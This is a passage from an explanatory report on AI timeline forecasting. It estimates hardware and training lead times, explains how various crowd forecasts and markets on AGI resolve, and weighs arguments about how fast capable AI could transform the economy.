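| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

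Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, which is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. Larger runs need more chips than any cloud company has to spare. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s to expand one of its research clusters. A chipmaker expanding a factory waits 12 to 18 months for equipment, then has to install it and learn to produce chips with few defects.

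Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, although the same article mentions eight months. The figures in the table fit the longer estimate better, because the wait grows from almost nothing to between four and five years as the investment grows by four orders of magnitude.

Build times vary widely between projects. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI allows four to five years for Meta's Hyperion. More recent projects have mostly been quick. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Quartz (2026) lists five sites due to open in 2026 with a capacity of at least a gigawatt, about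 the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI projected that the fastest of them, xAI's Colossus 2, would take 12 months to reach a gigawatt.

The full wait from the decision to build is longer than these times. Epoch AI dates the start of a project from permits or from satellite images of workers clearing the land, and by then the developer has usually chosen a site and arranged some of the power. The times are also partly estimates, because Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, unless images show that the cooling or power equipment is late.

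### Affordable but unavailable

In April 2026 Anthropic could not get enough servers even for its existing customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage limits and outages for paying customers. A developer in that position can afford a larger training run but can start it only by taking chips from customers or waiting for new ones.

For larger runs, the whole industry may not make enough chips. The 2045 run in the worked example needed more than 180 million chips at once. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so at that rate the order would take at least 90 years to fill. Production will have grown by 2045, and each chip will do more computation, but someone has to build the factories years before the developer places its order.

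Electricity is the more immediate problem in many places. The International Energy Agency (IEA) warned in November 2026 that data centres could double their energy use by 2030 and strain electricity grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, planned projects would together need more power than the grid now supplies at peak. Fewer than 100 large AI projects account for 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand (Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026, a Chinese news report on the agency's annual outlook).

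There are also delays in getting parts. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA found slow grid connections and shortages of transformers, power electronics and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers grew elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will grow another fourfold by 2027. A data centre designed for older chips may therefore be unable to power or cool new ones.

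Higher prices do not quickly fix these shortages. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that a turbine or transformer factory takes decades to earn back its cost, so at normal profit margins it is worth building only if demand from AI lasts for 10 to 30 years. A supplier that doubts demand will last that long will keep its customers waiting rather than build a new factory.

Location matters too, because a training run that companies in the US, France and Britain could all afford might be physically possible only in the US. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US generating capacity, but it would be half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

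### Paying before the money comes in

Companies can avoid much of the wait by starting to build data centres before they can afford the training run. Suppose a developer expects to afford a run in January 2030, and the data centre takes two years to build. If it starts building in January 2030, the lag before training is two years. If it borrows money and starts in July 2028, the lag is six months.

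Anthropic has done this on a large scale. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the project. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Before construction began, developers borrowed another $15.2 billion from investors for data centres at five sites.

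Lenders accepted the risk partly because two larger companies shared it. Broadcom, which supplies some of the hardware, agreed to cover most of the losses on the chip loans if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. The five sites belong to different projects, which already had land, permits and power connections, so work could proceed at all five at once.

A nine-month training run would use only 15% of a five-year lease, so the developer must justify the rest with customers or other research. If it can, it will already have many chips when a bigger run becomes worthwhile. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting more of their existing chips to training. Runs within that limit can start with almost no wait for hardware.

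Early ordering works only while lenders expect AI revenue to grow. Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. The Information, a technology news site, describes capital as the primary bottleneck, and Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a single gigawatt costs as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's loans are good evidence that one leading developer could raise such sums in early 2026, but not that lenders would finance a project ten times as large, or that they would do so after a fall in AI share prices. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI predicts that investors will prefer to scale up in steps and wait for results from each one. If they do, longer construction times also delay the decision to fund the next step, and a trillion-dollar cluster that would be built in about 2030 on current trends slips to about 2035.

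### The training run

Once the hardware works, the main training run takes months. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

A developer that wants a finished model by a given date can train for longer by starting earlier, but it then has to use older chips and algorithms. If technology improves by a factor of g each year, a run of T years achieves an effective compute proportional to

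T ÷ g^T

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(g). Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the compute a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so g is about 4.05. The best run length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, and a longer run would do worse than one that started later. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6 to 14 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) earlier put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

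If Epoch AI's trend holds, the typical leading training run will be as long as the longest useful run in May 2027, which implies runs of about seven and a half months in late 2026. Developers can do some of this training while a site is still under construction, because they build large sites one building at a time and can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run that has already started.

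The same arithmetic limits how far a developer can make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. With half as many chips, the same run would take twice as long, and if it would take more than about nine months, it is better to wait for improvements. If progress speeds up, the best run length gets shorter, so a developer needs more chips at once.

After the main run, developers train the model further on examples, feedback and practice tasks, so that it follows instructions and can do long pieces of work. There is much less public evidence about how long this stage takes. Barnett guesses six to twelve months, but that includes safety evaluation, some of which happens after the system already works and so belongs to the delay before release. An allowance of one to six months for the training alone is also a guess. It could be too short for AGI if the practice tasks take weeks, as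 Cotra assumes in the long-horizon anchors.

### From six months to four years

The total time depends mostly on what the developer already has when the compute becomes affordable. The table assumes three to nine months for the main training run, as Barnett did, and one to six months for further training.

| Hardware on the affordability date | Wait for hardware | Lag until the system works |
|---|---|---|
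| Chips already installed | None | 4–15 months |
| Building ready, chips still to buy | About 6 months | 10–21 months |
| Data centre still to build | 1–3 years | 16 months to just over 4 years |
| New chip factories needed | 4–5 years | Over 4 years to just over 6 |

Grok-3 is a rough real-world check on this delay. xAI built the Colossus data centre in 122 days, opened it in August 2024, and released the model in February 2025. The whole process, including construction, took about ten months. The build was one of the fastest on record, so most developers should expect to take longer.

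Some affordability dates already include part of the lag between affordable compute and a system's arrival. Cotra's spending forecast is for the year a training run ends, so her 2052 median already includes the usual waits for chips and training, and adding the full lag would count them twice. Forecasts of this type need to add only the time for further training and any growth in lead times. The full lag applies to forecasts of when a company could first afford the compute.

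For a system that developers can build with known methods, a reasonable range for the full lag is six months to four years, with one to two years most likely. The estimates for data centres and main training runs are fairly firm because they come from dozens of real projects. The estimates for later training and for how far ahead companies will order are weak, the latter because it depends on the companies' lenders. Nobody has measured the full lag across many systems, partly because no one records when a run first becomes affordable.

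## How long after training would a crowd question resolve?

The main crowd questions all resolve later than the day a system first works inside a company, because people outside have to learn that it exists. Some questions also require a company to use a certain word or an expert to be convinced. The delay depends on both what the developer does after training and how the question's author defined the event.

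### The events that settle the questions

Metaculus's questions about "weakly general" AI and general AI both ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Both questions use the date of the first public description of the system, which can be a talk, press release or paper. Nobody outside the developer has to be able to use the system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules of the "weakly general" question.

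The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, one of the tournament's two questions about the arrival of very capable AI asked when the first system to meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". A leak could make a system publicly known before its developer announced it.

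The other question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The answer depends on when one person is convinced and when he says so. Bostrom was born in 1973, so the 2100 forecasts make sense only as guesses about what he, or somebody like him, would say.

Some prediction markets settle on a company's own claim. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet app, requires a company to announce officially that it has achieved AGI. Calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough. The company must be well enough known for at least two of the listed news organisations to cover it, but the rules don't require the claim to be true. For Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, only an announcement by OpenAI counts.

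One recent expert survey uses a still later event. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports 2026 results from LEAP, a panel run by the organisation behind the XPT. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI, defined as a "commercially available" system, exists. The median forecast was 2050. Customers have to be able to buy the system and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, so an announcement alone would not be enough.

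Heron, the made-up system that passes everyone's test, first worked in September 2031. Its developer announced it in May 2032 and released it that November.

| Question | Event that sets the date | Date for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, both questions | Someone publicly describes the system and its capabilities | May 2032 |
| XPT, advanced AI | The public knows of the trained and tested system | May 2032, or earlier after a leak |
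| XPT, Bostrom | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Probably after May 2032 |
| Company markets | A company says it has achieved AGI | May 2032, if the announcement uses the term |
| LEAP | Most panelists agree that a system on sale is AGI | November 2032 or later |

The lag after arrival is therefore eight months for Metaculus and at least 14 for LEAP, although everyone is describing the same system.

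### From a trained model to a public one

Developers often use a new model internally before they announce it. Internal use need not delay the announcement, since some staff can work with the model while others test it. But a model that speeds up research gives its developer a reason not to announce it, because an announcement would show competitors what is possible.

Cotra expected a "non-trivial delay" between the end of a training run and its publication, but didn't estimate how long it would be. Hadshar also quotes Cotra's guess that some company had already trained an unreleased or proprietary model with two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar, at a cost of $2–8 million. Cotra assumed that spending was doubling every six months, so a factor of two to eight represents six to 18 months of growth. This indicates the delay only roughly, because AlphaStar was no longer new and companies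 never publish some proprietary models.

GPT-4 is a better-documented case. OpenAI's system card says the model finished training in August 2022, and the company announced it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned with what its users and developers wanted. Some of that work was further training, which already counts towards the time before a system works, so adding seven months to the arrival date would count it twice.

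GPT-4 was also in public use before its announcement. Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine in February 2023 and confirmed about five weeks later, in March, that it ran on GPT-4. If GPT-4 had met the test for a Metaculus question, its use in Bing during those weeks would probably not have counted toward resolving the question, because nobody had yet publicly described the system behind Bing.

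Safety testing can also prevent a release. Suppose Heron fails a safety test and its developer shelves it, but a newspaper finds out and describes what it can do. Under Metaculus's rules, the article might count as a "report available to the general public". The question could then take its date from the article, even though no customer had ever used Heron. A market that resolves on company claims would stay open, because the developer had not claimed anything.

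Government testing could also lengthen the wait. Suppose the law gives officials access to a model for 30 days before its release. Their tests would add about a month if they started only after the developer had finished its own, and nothing if both ran at the same time.

If a government forced a developer to withdraw a model it had already announced and described, the resolution date of a Metaculus question would not change, though a date that depends on commercial availability could. If officials objected before the announcement and the developer kept quiet, every public date would change, and outsiders might not learn why.

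If a developer intends to release its system, it is reasonable to allow a few weeks to eight months between a working system and a public description. The upper end comes mostly from GPT-4, and the lower end is a guess. A company that releases a new version every few months could test each one for seven months only if the tests overlapped. But a developer that believed it had built AGI might test it for much longer than it would test an ordinary update.

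### Tests and rulings

After the announcement, someone still has to decide whether the system meets the criteria. The rules of the harder Metaculus question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies, allow three ways to do this. Somebody can demonstrate that the system passes every test, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or a committee can decide by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. For the weaker question, the same kind of committee votes only if people disagree about whether a system qualifies.

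None of these steps has a deadline, and developers have little commercial reason to hurry them. The harder question requires a system that can direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. Our World in Data shows that the weaker question includes the SAT mathematics exam, taken by American school leavers, and requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A company that trains on a large part of the internet would struggle to promise that. Somebody may have to filter the data and train a model just for this question, even if existing models could easily pass the exam.

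However, a slow test or ruling does not delay the official date, because the question resolves to the date on which somebody first publicly described a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria". Suppose a university tests Heron in January 2033 and the committee rules in March that it meets the criteria. The question resolves as May 2032, when Heron was first publicly described. That date is eight months after Heron first worked, while the ruling comes 18 months after.

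The rule is less clear when the public learns about a system's abilities in stages. Suppose the May 2032 announcement covers only Heron's software and research skills, and the developer first shows Heron assembling the car in December. The committee could reasonably choose May, when the public learned of the system, or December, when the public learned of the last required ability. If engineers had to retrain Heron to control the robot, the system that passed might not be the one the developer announced in May.

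Backdating also means the date could already be in the past while people are still forecasting it. A company may have described a qualifying system that nobody has put through all the tests. If someone later runs those tests, the question resolves to the earlier date.

Markets on company claims avoid this problem because they resolve on the claim itself, but a company can decline to make one. One Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and it resolved as "no".

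### How the forecast dates have moved

The most recent Metaculus medians are from around mid-2026. Hadshar gives the medians from the end of October 2022, when the XPT closed, and the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gives those from about the end of October 2025.

| Metaculus median | October 2022 | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
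| Weakly general AI | 2028 | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI | 2040 | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | Not given | 32.8 | 28.1 |

The date for general AI moved about nine years closer, while the date for the weaker system hardly changed. The weaker system's date could not have moved as far, since the question's median was only about six years away in 2022. Another possible reason is that the question's unusual conditions, such as the limit on SAT exams, do not get easier to meet as models improve. A forecaster could think existing systems have the necessary abilities and still expect to wait for one that meets the conditions.

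The mid-2026 figures also imply, oddly, that superintelligence will arrive before general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and adding medians usually gives too early a date. Still, the rules allow this order, because a system could be far better than people at intellectual work before anyone has shown that it can direct a robot to build a model car. The general AI question would then stay open for a while after transformative AI had arrived.

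Traders expected a company to claim AGI sooner than Metaculus forecasters expected a system to pass the harder test. Around June 2026, the prices Solflare listed implied a 64% chance that some company would make the claim before 2029 and a 71% chance before 2030. The Metaculus median of November 2030 implies a chance below 50% that a system would pass the test by either date. The difference makes sense because any well-known company can make the claim without passing a test. For OpenAI alone, the prices Solflare reported for spring 2026 implied a 26% chance before 2028 and a 44% chance before 2030. Market prices are only rough probabilities, especially for contracts that tie up a trader's money for years.

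### Systems kept secret

A developer that never announces its system can leave a crowd question open indefinitely, but only if no competitor builds and announces a similar one. The question resolves on the first qualifying system that becomes public, which need not be the first that anyone built. If developer i has a working system at time a and waits for a time d before describing it, the lag after the first arrival is

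lag = min(aᵢ + dᵢ) − min(aᵢ)

where each minimum is taken over all the developers. Suppose Heron's developer decides to keep it secret for two years. A competitor is four months behind and announces its own system two months after it works. The question resolves six months after Heron first worked, not 24. Secrecy therefore adds most to the lag when one developer is far ahead, or when all the leading developers stay quiet for the same reason, such as a government order.

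On Metaculus, 97 people gave an 11% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a government project, and 129 people gave an 87% chance that it would belong to a for-profit company. Companies usually want customers and investors to know about their best products, but a company could still wait a long time to announce the first AGI while using it for its own research.

A small chance of secrecy can raise the average lag without changing the median much. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the public learns of a system four months after training and a 20% chance that it takes two years. The median lag is four months, but the average is eight.

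Rumours could move a forecast before the question resolves. Employees who know about a secret system could bet on it, and other traders would see the price rise. The market on company claims bans trading by anyone with important non-public information. *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew's article for The Information, describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. The better these bans work, the less traders can learn from the price about secret systems.

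Some forecasters avoid the announcement lag by predicting when the system will be developed. Hadshar notes that in January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that, by 2030, somebody would develop a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. A system developed in secret would count, but outsiders couldn't score the forecast correctly until they learned of it.

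### Resolving before anything transformative exists

A Metaculus question cannot resolve to a date before the system that resolves it exists. But that system may be much less capable than transformative AI (TAI), and a company can even claim AGI without having a system that would pass anyone else's test. If the question resolves before TAI arrives, the lag from TAI's arrival to the resolution date is negative. For example, if the question resolves in September 2027 and TAI arrives in January 2030, the lag is minus 28 months.

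Most of the XPT's superforecasters apparently expected the question to resolve well before AI transformed the economy, if it ever did. Their median year for the system that meets four criteria was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance that by then world output would have exceeded its previous yearly peak by more than 15% in at least one year, which was the survey's definition of TAI.

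The survey figures are less reliable than the tournament forecasts because participants had no incentive to be accurate and did not discuss their answers. Hadshar points out that some answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of the same rise in output by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070. That inconsistency is small compared with the gap between a 50% chance by 2060 and a 3.8% chance by 2070.

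Forecasters appear to expect Bostrom to affirm AGI some years after a system passes the four-part test. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between these figures reaches 50% at about 2077, 17 years after their median for the four-part test. The same calculation for all the experts gives about 2056, ten years after their median of 2046. These gaps suggest that forecasters expected Bostrom to require a more capable system than the test does, since they are too long to be mainly the time he would need to examine a new one.

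A few traders have bet on whether even the harder Metaculus question will resolve too early. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will be settled after that question resolves, based on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that the test was too weak. The market is tiny and uses play money, so this figure is little more than the opinion of a handful of people.

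Forecasters may not all be predicting the same event, either. Nobody knows how many of the 1,900 people who answered the harder question read its rules closely. Those who didn't may be predicting when AGI as they imagine it will arrive. The published median combines their answers with those of people who followed the rules, which require a robot to assemble a model Ferrari.

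## How long does a capable system take to change the economy?

A crowd forecasting question about AGI can resolve while the world economy is still growing at its usual 3% a year. Forecasters who define transformative AI by economic growth are predicting a later event, because people have to put the system to work before output can rise. If people adopt it slowly, growth may never reach the rate the definition requires.

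Cotra's growth standard is an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, or growth of about 32% a year instead of 2.8%. If a capable system eventually triples the output the economy would have had without it, the growth rate depends on how long businesses take to get the full benefit.

| Years to get the full benefit | Growth during those years |
|---|---|
| 4 | 35% a year |
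| 10 | 15% a year |
| 30 | 7% a year |

Only the four-year rollout meets the growth standard. With a slower rollout, the economy still ends up three times as large as it would have been without the system, but the growth-based forecast never comes true. A forecast of the system's abilities would come true on the same day however long the rollout took.

### Running copies on the training chips

A developer can start using a new system at once, because the chips that trained it can also run it. Suppose training takes 10^30 FLOP and lasts 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The cluster must then perform

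10^30 ÷ 10^7 = 10^23 FLOP per second

If each copy of the finished model needs 10^16 FLOP per second, Cotra's central figure for a transformative model, the same cluster can run

10^23 ÷ 10^16 = 10^7 copies

That is ten million copies working at about human speed. They can work all 168 hours of the week, so they would put in as many hours as 42 million full-time employees, or about 1.4% of the world's three billion workers.

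The cluster can run so many copies because training fits a huge amount of experience into a short time. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^30 FLOP covers 10^14 subjective seconds, or about three million years. To finish in four months, the cluster has to process ten million streams of experience in parallel. A developer that spread the same training over three years would need a tenth of the chips, but could run only a million copies afterward.

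Other estimates are higher. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky used Cotra's report to estimate that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In the example above, 10^30 FLOP would run only about three million copies for a year, so Karnofsky's figure implies either a much larger training run or a model that needs much less compute to run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute.

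As Davidson pointed out, there may be far fewer copies if AGI arrives early. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents can perform at most about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, enough for 170,000 copies at 10^16 FLOP per second each. The cluster in the example is about 60 times as powerful. The number of copies falls further if models think for longer before answering. If good work takes 100 times as much compute per second, the example's ten million copies become 100,000.

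The developer also needs its chips for research, the next training run and existing customers. It could rent more, since Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects training clusters to be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. But he adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world, or the software the copies work with, may respond too slowly for them to use that speed.

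A copy also replaces a worker only in jobs it can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million by comparing the tokens that AI systems process in a day with those a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. In their abstract, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) gave a higher figure, in the tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. So OpenAI already had the computing power for millions of digital workers in 2025, but world output did not jump because the systems could do, and customers gave them, only a limited range of work.

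### Why adoption could take decades

Earlier technologies spread slowly even after they worked well. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) describes how factories adopted electricity. Before the dynamo, a factory had one large central engine, and belts carried its power to the machines. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but owners had to be willing to redesign their old ones. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but Rinehart dates the turning point to after 1914–17, when looser regulation gave manufacturers room to experiment.

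In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow a similar course, and that its economic and social effects will take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms choose to use them, and finally organisations, laws and customs change. A faster first stage doesn't shorten the last one. In a slide talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises governments to "promote diffusion", which implies that policy could shorten the wait.

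One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is software that predicts which defendants will reoffend or which customers will make an insurance claim. The Deep View quotes their finding that such systems still use "decades-old statistical techniques", although the neural network design behind today's language models is nearly ten years old. They say safety is a major reason, since nobody can test a complicated model in every situation that might arise. This is good evidence of long delays where a mistake could put somebody in prison, but weaker evidence about routine office work, where an employee can check and correct the result.

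Narayanan and Kapoor also think researchers need experience from real use to make further progress. If so, slow adoption would delay the arrival of very capable systems as well as their effects. It would then be wrong to forecast an arrival date and add a lag for adoption. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges inside a laboratory with little help from outside users, so its arrival date would not depend on how quickly other businesses change.

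### Erdil's forecast from revenue

In 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, quantified the case for a long wait by estimating how much AI would earn if it did all the work that people can do remotely. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil multiplied this by four to cover the world, then lowered the result to $20 trillion a year because most countries have fewer such jobs.

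Erdil then estimated when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But annualised revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cited the internet industry as a precedent, since its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

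Erdil reached a similar date by applying the copies calculation to the whole world. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, equivalent to four million human brains if each performs 10^15. He estimated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 FLOP per second, around ten times the total for all human brains. He thought AI would at first need at least as much computing as the people it replaced, because it had become slower and more expensive as its tasks got longer and messier.

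A forum commenter objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI and is a poor measure of how much work AI does. AI developers' revenue is a closer measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. That is about $67 billion a year, and $20 trillion is about 300 times as much. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 45% a quarter, it would reach $20 trillion a year in less than four years. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% each time revenue doubled, as Erdil assumed for the industry, it would take about 20 years.

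Almost all of the difference comes from the assumed slowdown, and one company's sales aren't enough to determine how large that slowdown will be. Mowshowitz describes the 45% as a slowdown from earlier quarters but expects growth to pick up again. Some of Anthropic's new revenue may also have come from rivals' customers, and that revenue would not bring the industry any closer to $20 trillion.

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

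In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest that asked for the probability of AGI by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry, took this to mean that the systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043. They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

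| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
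| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

Much of this pessimism is about whether an affordable system will exist at all, not about adoption. The first three steps, which cover that question, bring the probability down to 3.8%, and the other seven reduce it by a further factor of ten. The running-cost step has the lowest probability because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times the 10^16 that Cotra assumed for a transformative model. At that rate, the cluster in the copies calculation could run no more than 1,000 copies. They were very unsure of this estimate and allowed for AI needing 10,000 times less computation.

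A critic in the essay's forum discussion thought this estimate conflicted with experience. The estimate implied that matching human eyesight should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet AI already equalled people on many visual tests.

The critic also objected to multiplying the probabilities of many steps. The result is too low if success at one step makes success at the others more likely, or if a very good result at one step can make up for a poor result at another. For example, algorithms that need much less compute would reduce the need for new chip factories.

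Multiplying the separate probabilities of several steps can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them succeed. In a hypothetical example, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. Each step considered alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The true probability is about 30%, because all ten steps will probably succeed if progress is fast. Once the first step succeeds, the probability of the second rises from 60% to 80%, and each further success raises the probability of the remaining steps.

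Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They wrote that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated" to give low odds, and said they had allowed for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also thought AGI would make some steps harder, since it might provoke regulation or war. It is a matter of judgement whether they raised the other estimates enough. Their 46% for chips and power still seems low for a world that already has the algorithms, fast learning, cheap operation and good robots, because almost every investor would then want to pay for more factories.

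### When AI can install itself

Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the main argument for a short lag. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire technicians and security experts and buy specialist software. An AGI could do that work itself. It could start connecting itself to a company's systems the day after the company signed a contract, and could also plan the training of human staff. Slow adoption today is weak evidence against this, since current systems still need people to set them up.

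The 2026 essay defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander calls the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs the diffusion gap, and gives a 25% chance that it will last less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Davidson also guessed about ten years for deployment, but his figure was for AI's spread from 20% to 95% of all economic tasks, so the two forecasts are less similar than they seem.

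Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC did by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies that make it, so Alexander cut the estimate for AI to ten years.

Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer gap. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a gap over ten years and attributes almost all of that chance to regulation. Yet the essay's only example, the driverless taxi company Waymo, lost only about five years to regulators. Alexander also expects AI to start in jobs that need no government approval and build a safety record there that helps it win approval elsewhere. Both points suggest a shorter gap than the essay's median, unless governments treat technology that replaces office workers more harshly than driverless taxis.

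In the essay's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and economic growth surges in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The surge therefore comes about six to twelve years after AGI. Alexander's median estimate is that AI clearly better than the greatest human experts in most fields will arrive only four years after AGI. Such AI would usually arrive before the first AGI had finished spreading through the economy, and could speed up the rest of that spread.

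Capable systems may change AI research with almost no delay, because AI developers use the systems they build. At Anthropic, for example, the model Claude wrote less than 10% of the code added to the company's products when its coding tool launched in February 2025. By May 2026 the figure was over 80%, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing the company's October share prospectus, reports that the figure had passed 90% by September.

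Anthropic went from occasional use to near-complete use in about a year and a half. That is close to the fastest adoption one could expect from any business, since no other business knows the product as well. The prospectus does not define a code contribution or state how much of Claude's code is used without human editing.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee an equally large effect, even inside the company. According to the prospectus, the amount of code per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 level, but METR estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing only about twice as fast as before. Writing code was only part of the work, and engineers still had to decide what to build, wait for experiments and review the results. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, far less than its share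 of the code.

### The economy in 2026

Few other organisations had gone nearly as far. US Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which they mostly completed in June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on national productivity appeared small. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated generative AI.

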